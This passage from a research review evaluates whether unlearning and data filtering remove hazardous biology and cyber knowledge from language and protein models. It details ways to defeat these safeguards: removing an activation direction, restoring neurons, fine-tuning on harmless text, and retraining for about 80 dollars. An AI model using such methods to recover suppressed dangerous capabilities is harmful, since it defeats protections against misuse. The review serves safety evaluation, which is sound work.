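score of letter *c* = *w*_c · *h* + *b*_c,

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w*_c is the direction for the letter and *b*_c is a constant. The letter with the highest score is the probe's answer. The researcher fits the directions and constants on some questions and tests the probe on others, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers could simply memorise the answers it has seen.

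The logit lens needs no fitting. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into logits for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. If the correct letter already has the highest logit there, the model has computed the answer by that layer, even if later layers suppress it.

Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Zephyr-7B and reported the result from the best layer. They also tried to undo the effect of unlearning on the activations. They ran texts from the forget set through the original and unlearned models and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. Then, while the unlearned model answered questions, they removed the component of its activations along that average difference. The results are percentages of correct answers.

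| Measurement | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, normal answer | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Biology, logit lens at the best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Biology, shift removed | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| MMLU, normal answer | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| MMLU, shift removed | – | 57.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 |

RMU looks like the most thorough of the three methods when tested with the logit lens, which finds almost nothing in any layer. But removing the shift restores the full score, which makes RMU look like the least thorough.

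The knowledge was in the weights, since it is hard to see how removing the shift could have supplied the answers. The directions are averages over many texts and are the same for every question, so they cannot indicate which of four options is correct. The 64.7 percent score is also far above what test-taking tricks would give.

The logit lens missed the answer because RMU disturbs an early layer, so the later layers never compute it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, gives the same explanation. It describes RMU as filling the activations with "junk" on hazardous topics, and reports that removing the junk mostly makes the model coherent again.

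Removing one direction can be enough to recover the knowledge. Suppose a token has two activations, 3 and 1, and unlearning adds 50 to the first, giving 53 and 1. Removing everything along the first direction leaves 0 and 1. The 3 is lost, but later layers can use the 1 again because the large number is gone. A real model has thousands of activations per token, so removing one direction does little damage. This is consistent with the RMU model's MMLU score, which hardly changed.

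### Why a failed probe says little about the weights

A probe or a logit lens reads the activations a model produces for a particular input, and the weights can hold a fact that this input doesn't activate. If a probe finds the answers to questions it wasn't trained on, the information is certainly in the model. Finding nothing is less conclusive, because the fact may be missing or the input may not have activated it.

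Jang and colleagues found little when they probed the ELM model's activations on the plain questions. When they put irrelevant text in front of the same questions, both the probes and the model's own answers did well. The weights were the same both times, so the poor first result could not have meant that the knowledge was gone. The discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* includes an extreme case, a hypothetical password model on which every probe would fail until someone typed the password.

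For the same reason, the failure of probes on RMU models is weak evidence of erasure. Li and colleagues reported this failure, and both Łucki and colleagues and Jang and colleagues confirmed it.

Removing the shift from the NPO model recovered only about 45 percent of its lost accuracy. The resulting score of 45.1 percent is no higher than the longest-option rule would give, so by itself it doesn't show that any biology knowledge came back. It isn't good evidence of erasure either. The intervention damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score by more than six points, and this damage may have masked knowledge that remained. NPO can also change weights in every layer, and a single direction per layer may capture too little of that change. Fine-tuning on harmless biology later restored the model's full score.

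Łucki and colleagues also looked for weights that mattered on hazardous text but not for general ability, and set them to zero. Deleting 0.9 percent of the weights raised the RMU model's biology score to 54.0 percent, and deleting 2.0 percent raised the NPO model's to 40.4 percent. Although this method alters the weights, deleting them is unlikely to teach a model virology, so unlearning had apparently added something that blocked knowledge the models still had.

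Both interventions succeed against RMU because they target how it works. Shankar and colleagues want tests like these, in which attackers know which unlearning procedure the developer used. They warn that nobody can currently certify that unlearning has removed the knowledge from a deployed model rather than only hidden it.

### Answer texts and single neurons

Most of these experiments score a model on the letter it outputs for a multiple-choice question. Jang and colleagues found that the logits of the four answer letters closely agree with the letters a model outputs, and took this as a sign that the answer format does not conceal knowledge in unlearned models. But a model can lose the ability to pick the right letter and still assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer.

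Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, two researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 publicly available models that had unlearned cyber security, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still received the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. The accuracy of these models on the standard test had fallen towards the level of guessing.

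Something similar happens when models forget by accident. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned new facts one after another until it could no longer answer any question about some of the earlier ones. When the model had learned a fact from repeated statements, the statement kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained during learning. When asked about a forgotten fact, the model mostly answered with the newest fact.

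Shone and Dunlap also looked at neurons, the units in each layer that produce individual activations. In the models with the best results on the standard test, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cyber security text than before unlearning, but responded little to other text. Their noise disrupted the calculation of the answer. Models that had gone through gradient ascent, NPO and some related methods seemed to calculate the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. That fits the Łucki table, where the logit lens recovered more knowledge from the NPO and refusal-trained models than their final answers showed.

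In some of the models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning recovered lost answers. Inc. Russia reports a total of about 460,000 neurons. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. However, the restored neurons come from the original model and could in principle bring the facts with them. It seems unlikely that a few dozen neurons held so much of what a model knew about cyber security, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

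Removing a direction avoids this problem, and on this the study agrees with Łucki and colleagues. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures for the K-FADE method and for CUT, which Li and colleagues announced with their benchmark. Removing a single direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer came first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

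The study appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which is for research notes and early findings. It did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still have it in a form that this measurement also misses. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly erased dangerous information might do badly on current tests, because the information is closely connected to knowledge the model is supposed to keep. If they are right, developers who choose the method with the best scores will tend to choose one that only hides the information.

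## Models that never saw the material

Filtered models, whose developers removed the hazardous texts before pretraining, provide a baseline for experiments on unlearned models because they never learned the material. If a filtered model and an unlearned model get the same score on a test, the test can't distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. If the same retraining then brings back the answers in only the unlearned model, its weights probably still contained the knowledge.

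The comparison depends on how well the filter works. Any filter misses some documents, and a model may infer part of the removed material from the texts that remain.

### Building an ignorant model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to exclude the biology that WMDP covers. They had a language model extract specialist terms from about 15,000 papers in the biology forget set and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

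The strict filter discarded every flagged document throughout training. The milder filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, which were ordinary web text. For the last 50 billion, which contained more science and more questions with answers, it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. In this last phase, the strict filter removed 9.36 percent of the documents and the milder one 4.96 percent. In the milder version, the team replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on a similar amount of science.

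On labelled test documents, the keyword list caught about 98 percent of the papers it was meant to catch, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. The catch rate may be lower on the open web, because the team labelled only web pages that the keywords had already flagged, so the test could not count the pages they missed.

Filtering takes little computation compared with training. The most elaborate version added 0.83 percent to the computation for a training run. That run took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips.

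### The score of an ignorant model

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the unfiltered model and the two filtered ones. The 405 questions are those that other language models could answer from the options alone.

| Model | All 1,273 biology questions | The 405 questions with telltale options | The other 868 questions | Questions without options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
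| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering lowered the biology scores and left general knowledge almost unchanged. The filtered models still scored about 40 percent on the full biology test, despite training on very little of the specialist literature. By the formula that corrects for guessing, that score would mean they knew a fifth of the answers. But when the options were not shown, they scored at or near chance, so most of that fifth probably came from cues in the options and from ordinary biology knowledge that helped rule some options out.

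A model of this kind that doesn't know the hazardous material therefore scores about 40 percent on the full test. Zephyr-7B scored only about 30 percent after RMU, although it started out stronger, at about 64 percent compared with 53. If RMU had removed only the hazardous facts, Zephyr-7B should have kept its ability to use cues and its knowledge of general biology, and scored roughly as well as the filtered models. A score close to 25 percent, which developers usually take as a sign of success, suggests that unlearning also disrupted how the model handles the questions.

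The same figure is a more realistic baseline for Deeb and Roger's recovery rates on biology. If a model without the knowledge would score 40 percent, then a model that recovers 88 percent of an original score of 65 percent has regained about 69 percent of the knowledge.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed biology quizzes along with biology papers, so the model saw too few quizzes. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the milder filtered model on nearly 99,000 extra quiz documents that contained none of the flagged biology. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

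To compare filtering with suppression, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, in which the safeguard has to hold while an automatic procedure disturbs the model's activations. The suppressed models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the 868 multiple-choice questions, even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, but slightly higher on the questions without answer options. A developer relying on the multiple-choice score would have preferred the models that had learned the material.

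### The same retraining on both kinds of model

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and circuit-broken models on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly began answering the biology questions again, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models provide the control that Doshi and Stickland's experiment with general web pages lacked. They had the same design as the suppressed models and went through the same training on Wikipedia articles, but gained nothing. The articles evidently did not supply the answers, so the suppressed models must already have had them.

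O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the biology forget set, a total of 305 million tokens. Their attack ran for 10,000 steps, while none of the earlier attacks they list ran for more than 3,000. This was a hard test because the forget set includes papers that experts had used to write the exam questions, so even a model without this knowledge could learn answers from the retraining text. The filtered models still learned slowly, and they resisted the attack far longer than the suppressed ones.

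Stephen Casper, who led the research with O'Brien, said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. That claim is too strong, because a filtered model can learn any subject from enough suitable text, as it learned everything else.

### A recovery that may be an artifact

One attack was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to a model's activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change while it answered the other questions.

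If the disturbance had released hidden facts, scores on both kinds of question should have risen. The team suspects that it instead made the models better at using cues in the answer options. If so, a researcher with only the multiple-choice scores would have wrongly concluded that the filtered models had hidden knowledge of biology that was missing from their training data.

The explanation isn't certain. Practice on 99,000 quiz documents had raised the scores by only two points, so it is odd that a disturbance fitted to 32 questions could improve test-taking much more. Perhaps the useful cues are specific to this biology test, which the quiz documents did not resemble. The questions without options could also miss a small recovery of real knowledge, because even the unfiltered model scored only 36 percent on them, about 11 points above chance, and a score on 1,076 questions can easily be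 off by two or three points.

### Open-book questions

A filtered model should still be able to answer a question about biology it never learned if it is given a text containing the answer. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions both with and without the abstracts.

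The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The models with circuit breaking still failed, although the abstract contained the answer.

A model that only lacks knowledge can still use the text supplied in an open-book question, so failing one means that the safeguard interferes with how the model processes the topic. Failure does not show whether the weights also contain the facts. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, which then failed the open-book test despite knowing hardly any of the material. The test therefore detects suppression rather than hidden knowledge. For an unlearned model, it also takes much less compute than retraining, since it requires only a prompt.

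Filtering and circuit breaking each cover a weakness of the other. Filtering survives harmless fine-tuning but cannot stop a model from using a document that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking can stop that, but a little fine-tuning undoes it. The models with both safeguards held up best overall, but none withstood fine-tuning followed by open-book questions.

### Protein models and a price of 80 dollars

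A study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities gives a much less favourable picture of how long filtering lasts (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). The study used models that read proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and their usual safeguard is to filter viral proteins out of the training data.

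The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8 percent of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 percent.

One test measured how badly a model predicts hidden letters in viral proteins it has not seen, and another how well it ranks the effects of mutations that laboratories have measured. Neither test has answer options to exploit, so both avoid the problems with multiple-choice tests.

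The table shows how much the widest filter increased the prediction error on viral proteins, and how much computation it took to reverse the increase. The recovery figures are for viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses. The dollar amounts assume $4 per hour for an H100, a common high-end chip.

| Model size (weights) | Extra prediction error on viral proteins (nats) | Computation to recover (10¹⁸ operations) | Approximate cost (dollars) |
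|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.29–0.44 | 1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 4.1–4.6 | 14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 14–24 | 47–79 |

An extra 0.26 nats of error means the model gives the correct letter a probability about 23 percent lower on average. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by less than 0.01 nats at every model size. Filtering therefore mainly affected viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size.

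The loss was also very uneven. When the filter removed only the viral proteins, the retrovirus family accounted for about 77 percent of the largest model's lost performance. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so performance on it had the most room to fall. Filtering only some viral families mostly reduced performance on those families. This supports the idea that precise technical material is easy to withhold when it comes from a small, identifiable part of the training data.

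Retraining the filtered model on the removed sequences restored its performance to that of the unfiltered model. The most expensive case cost less than 80 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective, but that its effect does not last if someone has the relevant data and modest computing power.

### Hidden knowledge or new learning

The filtered protein models had never trained on viral proteins, so the retraining must have taught them most of what they gained. Their recovery therefore has a different cause from that of an unlearned model, although the two look similar.

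The amount of data needed for recovery also suggests that the filtered models learned the material anew. Viral sequences were about 0.9 percent of the unfiltered training data. If they are about as long as other sequences, an unfiltered model trained on nearly 3 billion tokens of viral protein during pretraining, including repetitions. The largest filtered model reached the unfiltered model's level after training on 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens of the same material, a substantial part of what it had missed. By contrast, Zephyr-7B recovered from RMU after training on ten samples of general biology that did not contain the answers.

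Unlike Deeb and Roger's method, the retraining did not keep the facts used for training separate from the facts tested. Maiwald and colleagues removed close duplicates from the test, but proteins of one viral family resemble each other, so training on some of them helps with the rest. A high score after retraining therefore cannot count as evidence of hidden knowledge. In another run, the team left retroviruses out of both the retraining data and the sequence tests. The models recovered their performance on other viral proteins with about as much retraining as before, which shows only that they did not need retroviruses to learn the other families.

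Improvement after retraining does not always mean that a model had hidden knowledge. The team trained the largest filtered model on measured mutation effects for non-viral proteins only. Its ability to rank mutations in viral proteins still improved, with the correlation to laboratory results rising from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any such training. The filtered model had never seen viral proteins, so the gain came from getting better at predicting the effects of mutations in general. If a language model that had undergone unlearning recovered in this way from harmless data, researchers would take it as a sign of hidden knowledge.

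The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two models shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. Recovery experiments on skills therefore need a control model that never had the skill and goes through identical training. Factual tests are less vulnerable to this problem. The filtered language models gained nothing from Wikipedia, probably because few general skills help with specialist facts.

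A similar question arises for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, note that developers of such models rely on filtering to prevent misuse. Scale AI, which took part in their research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. The word "persist" doesn't quite fit material that was kept out of training. The model may have generalised from the genomes it was trained on, or some excluded material may have got through. Discussing another group's retraining of Evo 2, Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the model would have performed without filtering. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the ability the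 filter removed in the first place.

### Comparing the costs of recovery

The experiments measured different things in models of different sizes, so the figures in this table can only be compared roughly.

| Model | Text for retraining | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B after RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | General biology | 10 samples | About 92% of the lost accuracy returned |
| Two chat models after RMU or LLMU (Doshi and Stickland) | General web pages | 100 steps in most cases | Original biology score |
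| Filtered language model, about 1 billion weights (*DETER*) | Medical text | 0.1 million tokens | Prediction error of the unfiltered model |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | Specialist biology papers | Up to 305 million tokens | Resistance far beyond that of suppressed models |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | The removed viral sequences | 0.8–1.3 billion tokens | Performance of the unfiltered model |

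The figure for medicine suggests that recovery can be fast even when the knowledge is really absent. That filtered model needed thousands of times less text to recover than the other two. It had trained on only about 21 billion tokens, so it probably had less lost performance to regain. A model can also get better at predicting medical text by picking up the vocabulary and style, without learning many specific facts. The number of tokens needed for recovery is therefore a poor way to tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, as speed was in the experiments on unlearned models.

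The differences are very small when measured in dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack, which uses 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, would cost about 50 dollars on rented chips, and they treat it as enough to reverse the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues describe the model as resisting over the same 10,000 steps. The run takes about 10 chip-hours, compared with more than 15,000 to train the original model.

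Suppressed and filtered models differ much more in the kind of text needed to restore them than in the price. Almost any text restores a suppressed model, including text an innocent user might choose, while a filtered model needs documents that contain the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good ones could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. At that price, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computation. They also think truly hazardous data would be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute. For proteins, getting the data is much less of a barrier because most of the relevant sequences are public, though the 80-dollar figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing them.

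Someone who has collected the documents already has the information in a form people can read. Retraining a model on them may still make the information easier to use, especially for a beginner. But filtering forces an attacker to find the material elsewhere, whereas a model that only suppresses it can be made to supply it.

### Evidence from larger models

The largest filtered language models in these experiments have 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the systems companies now sell. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the biology test. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, scores 72 percent on the same test.

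Several results suggest that filtering works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports this trend for language models, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models. More training had a similar effect. In the protein model with 650 million weights, the loss from the widest filter grew from 0.06 nats early in pretraining to 0.15 at the end.

Filtering is "more effective" in larger models in the sense that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size widens as they grow. A larger filtered model can still be better at the forbidden subject than a smaller one. From the smallest protein model to the largest, performance at ranking viral mutations improved by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with viral proteins filtered out, about a third as much. If danger depends on what a model can do, rather than on how far it falls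 behind an unfiltered one, growth may eventually cancel out some of the protection.

In the protein study, larger models also needed more computation for recovery, and more training data relative to the pretraining text. Maiwald and colleagues report that the earlier work on token-level filtering found that this share of data fell as models grew. They trained each model only once, so the exact trend is uncertain. Even the largest requirement they measured is tiny, and extending the trend to a model hundreds of times larger would be guesswork.

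The evidence from companies is thin. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's experiment on a medium-sized model, but do not give its number of weights. Filtering lowered the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25, so the margin above chance fell by a third, which is the 33 percent reduction they report. Because the unfiltered model had shown little of the knowledge, the experiment could show little about how filtering affects a capable one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost ability, and left that to future work.

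They also found that a classifier can do well on a test and still make a poor filter. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents that a lighter one had flagged. The combination slightly raised the score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. The team had tested the classifiers on documents written by language models, which probably differed from real web pages. The claim that other filtered models never saw the material also rests partly on the assumption that their filters worked.

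Anthropic later judged filtering a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. An employee who works on its safeguards explained publicly that removing only very specific information had a relatively small effect, while broader filtering would probably make the models much less useful for science. He added that models increasingly look things up rather than rely on what they have learned, which agrees with the open-book test. He gave no scores or model sizes, so his explanation is hard to weigh against the published experiments. Other leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

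### When suppression is enough

The risk from knowledge that is hidden but not removed depends on what an attacker can do with the model. O'Brien and colleagues consider suppression plausible only where people use a model exclusively through an interface that the developer monitors. Those users can write prompts but can't change the weights or activations, and the developer can add separate programs to check inputs and outputs.

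Under those conditions, suppression has one clear advantage. A model with a search tool can find hazardous material that the developer kept out of its training, and only a safeguard that acts on the topic can stop the model from using it. A developer who keeps the weights private might therefore prefer a well-suppressed model to a filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the filtered model's ability to read what it never learned. A company could offer everyone the same model but give only approved scientists access to a database of sensitive biology.

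Some suppression still fails against prompts alone. Pan and Wang found that asking a model to reconsider brought back much of the biology that NPO had hidden. Many customers also want to fine-tune a model on their own documents. If a company lets them, harmless training could accidentally remove the safeguard, as the Wikipedia articles did with circuit breaking. The developer would have to retest the model or reapply the suppression after every such change. Private weights can also be stolen, and a thief could then undo the suppression as easily as someone who downloads an open model.

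If a model's weights are open, suppressing knowledge is at best a minor delay for anyone able to train the model. Filtering the training data offers more protection because people can't then restore the knowledge by training on whatever text is at hand. How much more depends mainly on how hard the missing data is to get, which may be very hard for some laboratory methods but is easy for most protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to control who can obtain the models or the data.

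Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help with models that have already learned the material. A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a trained model has to retrain from scratch, settle for suppressing it, or find a way to erase it from the weights.

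## Later methods meant to erase rather than hide

The loss functions of RMU and NPO do not penalise knowledge that comes back, so their failure under retraining may be a fault of these early methods rather than of unlearning in general. Later researchers have tried to build methods that withstand retraining. A method can slow retraining while leaving every fact in the weights, so the natural standard is a filtered model, which a model with truly erased knowledge should match under retraining.

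### Training against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, makes the attacker's fine-tuning part of the training procedure. It is a form of meta-learning, which optimises a model for how it will respond to further training. The program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text as an attacker would, and checks how much hazardous ability the copy has regained. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. In simplified form, the loss is

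*L*(θ) = mean over simulated attacks *A* of hazardous ability of *A*(θ) + λ × loss on the retain set,

where θ stands for the model's weights and *A*(θ) for the weights after the attack. Each update requires at least one simulated attack, so TAR needs much more computation than RMU.

This loss rewards making the model relearn slowly, which is not the same as erasing the knowledge. Even a model that never saw the hazardous text would learn something from the simulated attacks, so erasure doesn't minimize the loss. Training can also find weights that still contain the facts but resist these particular attacks. An attacker who uses a different learning rate or different text might then succeed.

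RepNoise (representation noising), also from 2024, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, to leave fine-tuning little structure to build on. But Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that RepNoise resisted relearning substantially less than their own method. Deeb and Roger's retraining test also recovered most of the facts from a model designed to resist fine-tuning.

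Another approach, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), steers training towards weights where small changes in any direction hardly affect the unlearning loss, so a short retraining should restore little of the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues combined SAM with NPO to unlearn cyber security in Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 27.7 percent. Retraining on four fifths of the questions raised accuracy on the rest to 57.7 percent, so SAM gave no lasting protection in this case.

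A claim that a model resists retraining covers only the attacks already tried. If the result is the highest score across all settings tested, trying more settings can raise it but never lower it. Wider testing overturned the early claims for RMU, which withstood Li and colleagues' probes and adversarial prompts but not Łucki and colleagues' retraining.

### The same answers from different weights

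An unlearned model can behave almost exactly like one trained on filtered data and still relearn much faster. Lee and colleagues showed this with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages were practically the same as those of the English-only model. They also trained a model from random weights to make the same predictions.

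Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model quickly regained the language, while the fresh model learned it about as slowly as the English-only one. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the models kept addition and subtraction but were meant to lose multiplication and division. They tried several learning rates and judged each model by the attack that recovered the most.

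This comparison avoids the usual problem with measuring speed, because the English-only model shows how long it takes to learn Korean from scratch. The formerly bilingual model must have kept something in its weights that helped it relearn Korean. We can't tell whether it kept Korean words and grammar or only some internal structure useful for learning them. No test of the two models' answers would have revealed this difference between them, since their answers were almost identical.

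### Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh one

The fresh model in that experiment suggests a way to erase knowledge. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher, and companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a teacher, then distilled the teacher into a student that started with random weights. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs but doesn't inherit the weights that still hold the teacher's hidden knowledge.

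They used three methods to suppress the teacher's knowledge: gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on the forget set. With all three, the students relearned much more slowly than the teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the teacher's suppression affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher still got 80 percent of the permitted problems right and only 1.3 percent of the forbidden ones. The RMU teacher got 62 and 6.8 percent, and its student resisted relearning less well.

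Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its old value and gains 0.06 times a random number. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

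Among methods that start from an already trained model, distillation has the best evidence of matching a filtered model. However, 500 steps is a short attack compared with the 10,000 O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. Korean also made up half of the pretraining text, so losing it is very different from losing a few thousand specialist facts. Lee and colleagues report that distillation made unlearning more robust on WMDP too, which is closer to the intended use.

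The student could also learn hidden knowledge by closely copying the teacher's probabilities. Many of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined still gave the correct answer text the highest probability. Distillation can erase only knowledge that no longer appears in any of the teacher's outputs, so the first step still has to suppress the knowledge thoroughly.

### Moving the changes to minor components

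Xiao and colleagues blame the fragility of unlearning on changes along a few dominant directions, which retraining quickly reverses. They therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes those directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss:

*P*(*h*) = *h* − Σ (*h*·*v*_k) *v*_k, summed over *k* = 0 to *K* − 1.

Here *v*_0 is the direction of the average activations on the forget set, and the other *v*_k are the *K* − 1 most dominant components. If a token has only two activations, 3 and 1, and the first lies along a dominant direction, *P* turns them into 0 and 1, so the unlearning loss no longer depends on the first.

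MCU made little difference by itself. The largest gains came from CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which Sondej and Yang published in 2025. CIR filters dominant directions out of each weight update. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions after retraining, for MLP Breaking alone and with the other techniques added.

| Method | Cyber security (%) | Biology (%) | Dates (%) | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
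|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 | 58.7–61.8 |
| with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 | 60.3–61.5 |
| with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 64.6–65.0 |
| with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 64.3–65.3 |
| with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 | 63.8–64.7 |

With 25 points subtracted for guessing, the model with CIR and MCU had, after retraining, about 20 percent of its cyber security knowledge, 4 percent of its biology and 14 percent of its dates, compared with 61 to 94 percent for MLP Breaking alone. General ability fell by at most slightly more than one point, so broad damage to the model doesn't explain the improvement. None of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested on knowledge from pretraining did nearly as well.

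Xiao and colleagues also checked that the choice of directions mattered. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy after retraining at 37.6 percent in cyber security and 29.7 percent in biology, about the same as with CIR alone. They then tried a stronger attack, which trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the retraining questions. After this attack, accuracy with CIR and MCU reached only 28.7 percent in cyber security and 28.0 percent in biology, while models unlearned with plain gradient ascent regained nearly all their lost accuracy.

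The test sets were small, with roughly 41 held-out questions in cyber security and 29 in biology. They are enough to show the large improvement over MLP Breaking but not to rank the best methods. CIR with SAM did better than CIR with MCU in cyber security and worse in the other two subjects. Xiao and colleagues also chose *K* partly by how little knowledge returned after retraining, which favours their method. In biology, accuracy after retraining was 36.7 percent with *K* = 2 but between 24.2 and 26.4 percent with larger values.

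Their scoring could also miss some knowledge. They report the average probability a model gives to the correct letter, not how often it ranks that letter first. A model that gave 28 percent to the correct letter and 24 percent to each of the others on every question would score 28 percent, although its top choice would always be right. This case is unlikely because retraining tends to make a model more confident, but a model that scores near 25 percent could still retain weaker traces of the answers.

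The theory behind MCU also predicts slower recovery rather than erasure. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, even a change along a minor component disappears if retraining lasts long enough. The held-out answers may have failed to return only because retraining on other texts gives no consistent signal for reversing such changes. Deeb and Roger's test can miss knowledge if each fact is hidden separately, and MCU might hide facts this way because it acts on what distinguishes one text from another. Comparing a model treated with MCU to a filtered model under the same attacks would help show whether MCU erases knowledge or only hides it.

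### Forgetting a fact in every wording

Peleg and colleagues think unlearning methods fail partly because of the training examples they use. They describe unlearning as a problem of generalisation, meaning how far training on some questions affects a model's answers to others. Unlearning has to remove a few facts, however someone asks about them, while preserving the rest of the model's knowledge, including similar facts. Their training and test set, SUITE, covers four topics with 25 facts each.

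One topic is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle, and an indirect one asks about the disaster of January 1986 without naming Challenger. Each question comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the tested wordings reveals it.

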